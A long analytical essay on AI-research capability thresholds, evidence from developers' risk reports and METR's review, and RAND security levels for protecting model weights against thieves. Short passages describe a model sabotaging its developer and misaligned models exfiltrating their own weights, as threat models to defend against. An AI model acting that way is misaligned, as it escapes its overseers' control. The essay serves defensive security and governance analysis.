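A threshold for protecting against theft would have to trigger before AI research accelerates, and depend more on the model than on its owner's organisation. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes halting development when a model's time horizon, a measure developed by METR, passes two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes half the time. This threshold would be easier to check than a generational improvement, but two months is over 300 working hours, and an evaluator would need many tasks of that length and reliable ways of marking them. The two-month limit is also meant for halting development, and theft might become worthwhile at a much shorter horizon.

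In November 2026 Pachocki suggested another measure, perplexity, as part of a common limit on how capable models may become before developers can monitor them better. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that a model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

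Exame reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. If these figures use natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2, but he doesn't know what they would be. He extrapolated this range and isn't proposing it as the limit.

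At the end of November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar proposal for shared capability thresholds. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they call perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ and would use it alongside other evaluations. Neither proposal is in force.

Perplexity is useful for judging the value of stolen weights because it is a property of the model. A copy has the same perplexity no matter who holds it, and a developer can measure it on the day training ends. But a model can predict code well without being good at research. Post-training can also make a model much more capable without improving the perplexity measured after pre-training, and developers can't compare their perplexity figures unless they use the same data.

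A more direct approach would be to simulate a theft. A developer could give a small team a copy of the model, publicly available scaffolding and a limited number of chips, but no access to the company's code or records. A similar team would do the same research with the best open-weight model. The difference in their progress would roughly show how much the weights would help a thief who lacks the developer's workflow and could otherwise use an open-weight model. The experiment would be expensive, and a few months' work by two small teams could easily mislead. Neither Anthropic's policy nor Google's calls for such a test. Even with rough results, though, a developer could base its threshold on how many months of progress a particular kind of rival would gain from the weights.

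## Where current models stand against the thresholds

Anthropic concluded several times in 2026 that its models had not reached its threshold for AI research. It became less sure of this as the models improved, partly because they had begun to pass the tests it relied on. Nearly all the evidence comes from inside the developers, and experts interpret it differently. Some observers take the use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others consider it "a mundane extension of existing software tools," according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which describes a workshop the Georgetown University research centre held in July 2025.

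### How developers judge research ability

The most direct method is to give the model a research task and mark the result. A tester might ask it to make a training program run faster, or to find out why an experiment failed. Developers can repeat such tests on every new model before anyone starts to depend on it. But a tester must be able to check the answer, so these tests usually leave out deciding which problems are worth working on.

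Developers also learn more from a failed test than from a passed one. A model that can't fix a broken experiment in an afternoon can't replace a researcher, but a model that can may still be very bad at planning a month's work. Once a model passes almost everything, the test is saturated. It no longer gives any reason to think the model falls short of the threshold, and the next model can't score noticeably higher.

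Developers also survey their staff, who know things that tests miss, such as whether the model can turn a vague assignment into useful work within a week. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and staff could be biased because their employer's plans may depend on their answers.

Logs of internal use depend less on anyone's opinion. They can show how many agents are running, how much code they write and how often someone has to correct them. But these numbers can change without the model getting better at research. The company may have bought more chips, improved its scaffolding or told everyone to use agents more.

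Finally, a developer can measure how fast its models are improving. This comes closest to measuring what the acceleration thresholds are about, but the evidence comes late, and nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI. Google DeepMind relies on its own rate of progress anyway, because it doesn't expect others to put significantly more effort into AI research.

### The February report and METR's review

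Anthropic plans to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. They cover all its models, including those it uses only internally. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low." It found that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could carry out long software engineering tasks to a high standard but was far from able to automate all research work.

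Most of Anthropic's task tests had saturated by then, so this judgement rested mainly on the survey of 16 staff. Reportedly, none of them thought Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines how Anthropic got that result. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and some other unpublished material.

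The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." Someone who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. Even if everyone had chosen this answer, the result would have been consistent with a nearly even chance that the model would soon reach the threshold. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in a percentage.

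The result was not unanimous at first, since five of the 16 chose a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them to clarify their answers and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. METR saw summaries of these exchanges and found no sign of strong pressure. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so it could correct mistakes that overstated the risk but not those that understated it.

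One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question, and stated in its report that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. Anthropic could accurately have reported that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

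METR expected Anthropic to correct this in its report, so it also published an updated review without that objection but with its other criticisms of the survey. The survey's title referred to the threshold that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the table with the crucial question had a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see." METR thought this could have nudged people towards lower answers. It also doubted that staff who had not used a model for long could estimate the most it could do with better tools. METR was wary of such estimates because of its own trials of AI's effect on software developers.

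The other main problem, separate from the survey, was that Anthropic treated the model's inability to fully automate research as enough to show that the risk was low. METR argued that progress could be massively faster without full automation if AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of research. METR marked itself "uncertain" about whether Anthropic's finding on full automation was enough to call the risk low.

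METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model, months of public use without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research, and some of the unpublished material, including examples of the model's mistakes. With only the original report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion.

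METR was not fully independent in this work. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. In future work, METR wants companies to be able to redact only sensitive details. Its conclusion covers only Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Part of its reasoning relies on public experience with a model, so that part can't apply to a model that the developer never releases.

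### From Mythos Preview to Model 2

In April Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which had improved faster than the earlier trend. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the company's assessment, reports that Anthropic attributed the extra progress to advances by human researchers rather than to AI speeding up the research. The company judged that the model could not replace its research staff, especially senior staff, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model.

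The attribution matters because Anthropic's acceleration test requires automation to have plausibly played a substantial part. Outsiders can do little to check the attribution. A researcher who has a good idea, asks Claude to test ten versions of it and keeps the best one might honestly call the result a human advance, although it might have taken her months longer without Claude.

Anthropic's next two rulings were firmer. In June it judged that Mythos 5, its most capable model so far, was still well below the company's human engineers in automated AI research. In July it found that Claude Opus 5 was about as good at AI research as Mythos 5, was not close to replacing the company's research staff, and did not meet the test for dramatic acceleration.

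The second Risk Report, published on 14 August and covering the period up to 15 July, rated the risk from automated research "low," with less confidence than before. Axios makes clear that the rise from "very low" to "low" reported in some press coverage referred to misalignment, the risk that models pursue harmful aims of their own. It is less clear whether the rating for automated research changed. The February report listed it as "very low" in its summary table but also called the risk low for the time being, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes the rating as unchanged.

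There were two reasons for the lower confidence. Anthropic's most concrete task tests no longer registered improvements in its models, and the company was using a new internal model, Model 2, for coding, generating data and other engineering work. It described Model 2 as a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, although a smaller jump than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or roughly a month of normal progress. The gap was much wider on CoBench, a new test in which models must find the root cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 50.3% and Model 2 62.8%. Anthropic thinks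 a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff.

One explanation, which thezvi suspects is right, is that Anthropic trained Model 2 mainly for its own research and put little effort into the general skills that count towards the index. If so, a general index can understate how useful a model is for building other models. But CoBench has flaws too. Mythos 5 did worse on it than its predecessor, so a few points either way may not mean much, and it is unclear how Anthropic could know what 85% represents before any model has scored that high. CoBench also uses problems that people had already noticed and judged worth solving, so it doesn't test that part of a researcher's job.

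Staff opinion also seems to have changed. In February, Anthropic ultimately had no participant on record as expecting Opus 4.6 to replace an entry-level researcher soon. By August, in thezvi's account of the report, substantial numbers of engineers said that AI might be able to replace junior employees within several months. The threshold requires replacing everyone, so Anthropic could accept these engineers' view and still rule that no model had reached it.

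Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff about working with Mythos Preview, the median reported gain in output was fourfold, according to gentic.news (2026). The two reports are consistent if algorithms improve with the square root of research effort and account for half of progress, as in the earlier examples. Even a true fourfold gain in effort would then make overall progress only 1.5 times as fast.

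Measured progress is also ambiguous. Anthropic's Opus models had stayed on the trend line from earlier progress, while the Mythos models were several months ahead of it. *AI hallucinating misleading information* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the report showed capabilities growing faster than a straight line even though the doubling test had not been met. thezvi finds it hard to believe that AI could be helping so much while models stayed on the old trend line, unless progress is getting harder. If it is, AI may be offsetting a slowdown that would otherwise be visible.

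Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning. It considers the danger most relevant to its decisions to be a much larger acceleration, in which effective compute grows by a factor of 10³ to 10¹⁰ within a year. At the normal rate in Anthropic's example, 9× a year, that would be about 3 to 10 years of progress in one. The judgment that the pace has not doubled therefore places current models considerably short of the worst case, though the gap might shrink quickly if each acceleration led to further acceleration.

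The threshold also covers other fields of research, but there is less evidence about them. Anthropic interviewed specialists, one of whom estimated that AI had made robotics research about 10% faster. In biotechnology, AI had not yet changed development times much, because physical work limits how fast projects can go.

No outside review comparable to METR's seems to have accompanied the August findings. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some oversight of the company, had the authority to request one and had not done so. thezvi expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic would change the threshold or find a reason to disregard the result. He also expects Anthropic to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically had not. If he is right, the rulings mainly reflect how dangerous Anthropic's leaders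 think a model is, and the exact wording of the threshold matters less.

### How much of the work Claude leads

On 17 September Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index, which is meant to measure how much of the company's AI research Claude does. The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. The levels that matter most here are AL3, where Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of a task under close direction, and AL4, where it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

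In August Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. To reach AL5, it would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution by itself, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Anthropic based the ratings on internal work records, including Slack messages.

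The share of work that AI leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but that share is a poor guide to how much faster the work goes. In the February survey, when Claude led almost nothing, staff already thought it had doubled their productivity. If that estimate was even roughly right, most of the gain must have come from work in which people were still closely involved.

Amdahl's law gives some idea of the range. Suppose the percentages refer to the time that the work would take people without AI. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time at all and the rest went at its old speed, research would go 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times faster. But Claude also helps with the other work. Assume that it makes the 26% ten times faster, does nothing for 10% of the work, and makes the remaining 64% x times faster. The overall speed-up is

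1 / (0.26/10 + 0.10 + 0.64/x).

Research goes about 1.5 times faster when x is 1.2 and about 2.9 times faster when x is 3. The index is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether research output has doubled, let alone whether progress has.

The ratings are uncertain too. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged that such measurements have no standard method and that using AI to assess AI-generated work carries risks. A model that rates work records might rate an unfinished task as finished because an agent's summary sounded confident. If it made the same mistakes in February and August, the change between the two months would be more reliable than either month's figure. But agents produced far more of the records by August, so this kind of mistake may have become more common.

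The boundary between "collaborates" and "leads" is also a matter of judgement. An engineer might give Claude a one-line instruction, check on it twice and change a setting, which one rater could call supervision and another close direction. Reclassifying a large group of such tasks could change the figure considerably, even if people worked in the same way.

Anthropic also disclosed that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the publication the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The publication is good evidence that Anthropic has reorganised much of its research around agents. But the number of agents mostly reflects how much computing power the company chose to devote to them, and many may be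 doing work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

There is some direct evidence on research judgement, which Claude would need for full autonomy. For its June essay, Anthropic compared models with its researchers at choosing the next step in a research session. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic still considered judgement, including choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends, the main human advantage. The comparison tested the choice of a next step in a project somebody else had started, which is a much smaller decision than choosing the project.

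### OpenAI's research intern and an outside test

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern." It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI stressed that people still set the research priorities.

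Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks, so the agents must have completed fewer than half of all such tasks without help. This fits the word "intern" and doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, since its definition allows for human direction.

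The value of such help depends on how long the interventions take. Suppose a task would take a researcher six hours. If she spends half an hour writing instructions and another half-hour correcting the agent, she saves five hours, but if she has to read everything the agent did to find one error, she may save almost nothing. Both cases count equally toward the share of tasks that need intervention.

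The intern milestone isn't one of the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The nearest is High, for a model that helps each researcher as much as a good mid-career research engineer would. An intern sounds less useful than that, but OpenAI's system can run in many copies, day and night, and together they might well help a researcher as much as one experienced engineer. Finding out would require measuring the researchers' output, because the length of the tasks doesn't show how much the system helps them.

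Outside researchers have found a similar split between carrying out research and judging it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

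Two case studies can't establish how often agents fail, and developers have produced stronger models since. The original authors may have been demanding judges of work on their own questions, but they were also the most likely to notice a subtle mistake. Still, the finding fits what developers report about their own agents, and it comes from people who don't sell models. It also shows why an increase in agents' engineering work may not produce an equal increase in good research.

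### What a stolen copy would add

None of these measurements shows how much the weights alone would speed up another programme's research. Some of the rise in Anthropic's index must have come from better models, but some probably came from better scaffolding and new habits among its staff, which a thief would not get by copying the weights.

CoBench is closer to a test of the model itself. But its problems come from Anthropic's own research, and a programme with different code and hardware would have different problems. A high score might overstate how much the model would help such a programme, or understate it if the programme mostly needed help with well-known methods.

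The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues worked outside the company that built the model, so their conditions were more like those a thief would face. METR's tests have the same advantage, but they show whether an agent can finish a task, not how much faster a team would work with the agent than with the best model it could otherwise use.

Anthropic's finding that its research is not yet twice as fast allows a rough estimate for a programme much like its own. Suppose overall progress is actually 1.5 times as fast, as in the calculation from the staff poll, and a thief who takes the weights gets half of that gain. This matches the modest speed-up in the earlier table, so skill at AI research would account for at most a fifth of what the thief gains, and the head start would account for the rest.

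Anthropic and OpenAI measure only how much a model adds to the work of their own staff, so the gain is harder to estimate for a programme with plenty of chips but few good researchers.

The estimate for Model 2 depends on which score is trusted. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each index point provides 9% more research effort, so Model 2's 1.5-point advantage over Mythos 5 would provide about 14% more. An advantage of that size would barely change the overall rate of progress of a thief that could already use Mythos 5. The 12.5-point gap on CoBench suggests that Model 2 may be considerably more useful for research than that, but outsiders can't test it.

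## Which attackers the weights should be protected from

A developer has to decide which attackers to protect a model's weights from, because keeping out an amateur is fairly cheap but a company may not be able to keep out a determined foreign intelligence agency alone. Organisations with large data centres have the most to gain from stealing a model that is good at AI research, and some of them are states that also employ the best hackers.

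### RAND's classes of attack

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024, to describe the protection they recommend. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials. They sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number.

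| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million |
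| OC4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, for a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, for years | Up to $1 billion |

The classes describe single operations, so the same state can appear in more than one. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. The class of attack a company should expect from a state therefore depends as much on how badly the state wants that company's weights as on how strong the state is.

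The classes differ in other resources as well as money and staff. An OC4 attacker can also draw on a state's legal protection and its ability to intercept communications. An OC5 attacker has infrastructure built up over decades and expertise years ahead of anything public.

Insiders are hard to place on this scale. A disgruntled senior researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a criminal syndicate, but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND put both in OC3 because a robust defence against either takes about the same investment, even though the measures needed only partly overlap. SL3 includes both sets of measures and is the first level meant to stop insiders. RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a company that has only reached SL2.

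### What it means for a level to hold

RAND's researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, including cracking passwords, bribing staff and armed break-ins. For each class of attacker, experts scored from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation using each method was to succeed. They assumed the target was an average technology company with basic security or, for methods of defeating a particular defence, a company with that defence.

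RAND then generally assigned each defence to the lowest security level at which it was needed. For example, if an attack method scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but 3 for OC4, the defence against it would first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for OC3 and below but feasible for OC4 or OC5. RAND adjusted the resulting lists in further discussions with experts, partly to add extra layers of defence in case one failed.

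RAND counts a security level as protecting against a class of attackers if a system at that level can "likely thwart" their operations. An SL4 system can likely thwart most OC4 operations, but the wording is weaker at the top of the scale, where one can only plausibly claim that an SL5 system would thwart most OC5 operations. RAND doesn't attach a probability to any of these phrases.

Even a low chance of failure can add up, because a state can try more than once. If each operation had a 10% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of five would succeed is

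1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

After ten attempts it would be about 65%. Real attempts are not independent, because the company and the attacker may each learn from a failed attack.

There is also the least evidence about the strongest attackers. RAND's experts agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 could do than about what OC4 and OC5 could do. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer might not discover for years that its SL4 system had failed.

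RAND mostly assumes that a state attacker is foreign and wants to copy the weights in secret. A company would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government if that government's intelligence services were willing to use state power against the company.

### The levels that developers recommend

The table matches the thresholds for AI research to the protection that each developer recommends or requires.

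| Threshold | Protection |
|---|---|
| Google, acceleration level 1 | SL3 |
| Google, automation level 1 | SL4, for the whole industry |
| Anthropic, automated research | Roughly SL4 for the whole industry, plus protection against the company's own insiders |
| OpenAI, High | Controls that meet OpenAI's own High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not yet specified, and OpenAI must halt development until it is |

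OpenAI's requirements are hard to compare with the others because the company doesn't express them on RAND's scale. That leaves it unclear which class of attacker a model at the High threshold should be safe from.

Google DeepMind adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not its lists of measures. A Google model at SL3 should be safe from roughly the attackers that RAND had in mind, though Google might use different measures. RAND said that its lists were neither a complete standard nor rules to comply with. Google's approach lets it replace outdated measures, but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a model has SL3 protection. Google also leaves itself room to accept a lower level, for example if its security matches what others apply to similar models, but it describes its recommendations as minimums and says that its actual security may often exceed them.

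Anthropic presents SL4 as a recommendation for the industry and does not promise to reach it alone. It wants developers to show that stolen weights would not make any group, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. SL4 may not be enough for that, because it is meant to stop a state's standard operations, and a foreign agency might well make stealing an automated AI researcher one of its top priorities. That would be an OC5 operation, which calls for SL5.

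Anthropic seems to have recognized this problem by May 2025. Its policy then required protection against state-level theft for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and Anthropic said that even more protection might be necessary. It now plans research into "unprecedented levels of security" against the best-resourced attackers.

Others are trying to work out what SL5 would involve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) is the first version of a standard for AI data centres. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people from AI companies, chip suppliers, data centres and national security are working on a standard and a plan for reaching it. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by a co-author of RAND's report, proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

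Developers are probably still some way from even SL4. The speaker in *Security*, a talk from May 2025, guessed that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3 in 2026. IAPS's *After Mythos* is more pessimistic and warns that most of these companies are vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as states. These are outsiders' estimates, since companies don't publish enough about their security for anyone to check. If the newsletter is right, meeting Google's recommendation of SL3 would take little more than developers already do, but reaching SL4 would be a large step.

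### Why weapons and AI research call for different protection

Google recommends less security for models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons than for models that accelerate AI research. For the weapons-related models it recommends SL2+, a level it added to the scale. SL2+ is SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

Google reasons that a model of this kind would most help people with low to medium resources, who are probably less able to steal weights than an OC3 group. A terrorist cell that needs an AI model to explain laboratory work probably doesn't have ten professional hackers. A state that could steal the model would gain less from it, because it can already hire biologists.

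With AI research, the groups that gain most are often good at stealing too. The table gives rough judgements for both kinds of model.

| Attacker | Likely class | Gain from help with known biological weapons | Gain from faster AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur or small terrorist cell | OC1 or OC2 | Large | Almost none |
| Criminal group | OC3 | Mainly from selling the weights | Mainly from selling the weights |
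| Commercial rival | OC3 | None | Moderate, or large if it is far behind |
| State with a large AI programme | OC4 or OC5 | Small | Large |

Anthropic's recommendations follow a similar pattern. The company recommends precautions against opportunistic theft for models that help people with basic training make known weapons, and roughly SL4 for models that could help a well-funded team of scientists design new ones. Better-resourced groups would benefit from the second kind of model, and they are also better able to steal it. Anthropic also recommends roughly SL4 for automated AI research.

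However, the group that steals a model may not be the one that uses it. A criminal gang with no data centre could sell the weights to a state laboratory, and a state could steal a model that helps with weapons and then lose control of its copy. The weights are therefore worth protecting from OC3 attackers even if none of those attackers could do AI research.

Google also considers how well society could cope with a theft. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that is very good at cyberattacks, but still recommends only SL2+, because defenders could respond with automated defences. It doesn't make this argument for AI research, where it expects the effects of a theft to last.

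By this reasoning, SL3 looks too low for Google's acceleration level. SL3 should stop a commercial rival's spies and most criminal groups, but it isn't meant to stop a state laboratory, which could gain more than either. Google responds with its point about workflows, arguing that the weights alone are worth too little to justify security that would substantially slow innovation.

If that reply is right, theft would do less harm, but the likely thief would be no weaker. The reply is also weakest for a state laboratory, which already has research workflows and may be able to steal the developer's. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended RAND's scale to research methods and found them harder to protect than weights, because they are spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The experts they consulted rated spying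 through human contacts as highly feasible for every class of attacker. If Google's workflows are worth more than its weights, a state might take both, and Google would need to protect the workflows at least as carefully as the weights, but the levels it recommends apply only to the weights.

A better argument for SL3 is that stronger protection would slow innovation. A developer that slowed its own research to protect a slightly useful model could lose more of its lead through the delay than through a theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts mostly agreed on how necessary and how expensive the highest levels of protection for methods were, but not on whether the benefits were worth the cost for a particular company.

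SL3 therefore seems reasonable for a model that speeds up AI progress by 25%, since most of what a thief would gain is the head start that any frontier model provides. But Google's acceleration level covers everything from a substantial speed-up to just short of full automation. A model that tripled the pace of progress while people still chose the projects would get the same SL3 recommendation, even though a thief could gain far more from it. SL4 would suit such a model better. Google could fix this by adding an intermediate level with a numerical threshold.

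### Whether a developer can leave out some insiders

Anthropic gave a different reason for limited protection in its May 2025 policy. It argued that theft was not the main danger at AI R&D-4, its threshold for models that could replace an entry-level researcher. The policy required models at that level to meet Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard.

Under this standard, Anthropic had to protect its weights against criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and state campaigns that attack many targets with known methods. It did not have to stop states that specifically targeted Anthropic, or about ten other groups with state-level resources. The standard covered what Anthropic called basic insider risk, meaning the risk from employees with no access to the systems that process weights. Until May, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. That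 month it excluded employees who had access to those systems or could request it, along with any insider a state had compromised.

ASL-3 was therefore weaker than RAND's SL3 in this respect, since RAND's OC3 includes a senior member of the research team.

Anthropic had a separate reason for each danger. A model that helps with biological weapons is most dangerous if many people can use it without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. Anthropic also thought so few employees could steal the weights that they added little to the risk. For AI R&D-4, the main worry was sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require theft.

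This assumes that a model that can replace only junior researchers isn't worth a state's effort to steal. But a laboratory with few researchers may gain much more from such a model than the model's owner does, as in the earlier example of a thief with only 50 researchers. As METR points out, research could also accelerate well before it is fully automated.

The exclusion also leaves out the people best placed to steal the weights. Having few such employees makes it less likely that one of them happens to be a thief, but a state that wants the weights can look for one it can bribe or threaten. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk and deserved significant effort. Outside contractors can also be a problem. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's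 Mythos Preview model. The group apparently used the model without taking its weights.

The dangers of sabotage and theft are partly related, because a model that wanted to sabotage its developer might also try to copy its own weights to an outside computer. *Threat Model*, from a preview of the SL5 standard, treats misaligned models as a distinct kind of insider threat and says that the defences against them overlap substantially with those against states. Google notes that securing the weights helps to stop a model from exfiltrating itself.

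Anthropic's argument was fairly strong for the models of May 2025, which were poor substitutes for even a junior researcher. It is weaker now that a substantial number of its engineers think AI might soon be able to replace junior employees. Anthropic no longer has a threshold at that level, but it has promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It doesn't say in its current policy whether those protections now cover the insiders it excluded.

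For models that cross its present threshold, Anthropic recommends protection against theft and misuse by any insider, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff. A chief executive could misuse an automated AI researcher without copying the weights, by using internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products or by having someone secretly alter the model. Anthropic thinks preventing this will probably require rules for internal use, along with monitoring and access limits that even the people in charge can't get around.

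### How AI changes what an attacker can afford

RAND's attacker classes describe what a given number of skilled people can do with a given budget. AI agents that can hack may let a smaller group do the same work, which would put that group in a higher class without a larger budget.

Suppose an OC4 operation costs $10 million, all of it for labour, and agents can do 90% of the work at a hundredth of the usual cost. The operation would then cost

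$1 million + $90,000 = $1.09 million,

which is close to the budget of an OC3 group. If agents could do only half the work, it would still cost about $5 million. As with AI research, the work that people still have to do limits the saving.

Models have become much better at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of these skills. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recently broke through a complex simulated network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. A test network may be easier to attack than a real company with people watching for intruders, but OpenAI's unreleased model did break into a real company, Hugging Face.

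Cheap hacking agents would help a criminal group most in attacks that depend on finding flaws in software, and less in those that need spies or physical access. RAND's list of attack methods includes having a large supply of zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Experts disagreed about which attackers could get them in 2024, and a model that finds such flaws cheaply would probably let more groups get them. But unlike an intelligence agency, a criminal group still couldn't tap a country's telephone network, threaten an employee's family abroad with arrest, or count on its government to protect it from prosecution.

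Most attackers can't freely use the best models. Epoch AI estimates that the open-weight models they can use without monitoring are some months behind in cyber capabilities. A developer could use its own stronger models to find and fix flaws during that time. It's unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, but that probably depends on how quickly a company can fix the flaws its models find. An attacker needs only one route that works, although a company can inspect its own code, which is an advantage.

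States could also benefit from AI agents. The number of skilled staff limits how many operations an agency can run at once. If AI agents took over much of the work, the agency could give more targets the attention it now reserves for a few, and a company that was once a low priority might face something closer to an OC5 operation.

RAND's experts scored what attackers could do in 2024, so its lists of measures may already be too weak for the levels they belong to. A developer could complete the SL3 list and still lose its weights to a small criminal group with a good hacking model. Google's decision to adopt the goals instead of the lists helps, because a developer that promises to stop OC3 attackers has to add defences as those attackers improve.

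## How weights are protected and what it costs

A developer can't keep its weights locked away, because chips have to load them whenever anyone uses the model. A single barrier also would not stop every class of attacker. Anthropic plans for attacks through six routes: staff computers, outside software suppliers, physical break-ins, cloud services, accounts that gain more rights than they should have, and transfers of data out of the company. Some of its measures block attacks, and others help staff detect and contain them.

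### Fewer copies and fewer people

Developers must guard every copy of a model's weights. Training alone produces many copies, because developers save the weights at intervals so that they can restart a run after a failure. Serving the finished model to customers requires more. In February 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 through its own service and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company expects its weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing power from providers whose security varies.

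Keeping the copies on a few well-guarded servers makes theft harder for every class of outside hacker, because fewer systems provide a way in. It helps against insiders only if few people can open the files. Most researchers don't need to open them, because they can send requests to the model through an interface, as customers do. In October 2024 Anthropic planned to give its researchers tools for working without direct access to the weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists a stricter idea from February 2026, a pilot in which everyone would work through an interface, even for research and training. The pilot was one of seven candidates for ambitious security projects, but Anthropic started two others in April.

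Some staff need the weight files, and at Anthropic a second employee has to approve their access. This is meant to stop a single dishonest employee, or a hacker who has taken over one person's account. Under the 2024 plan, the person requesting access also has to give a reason and confirm the request on a hardware device, and then gets temporary access with only the permissions the task requires. Users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, which limits how long a stolen login is useful.

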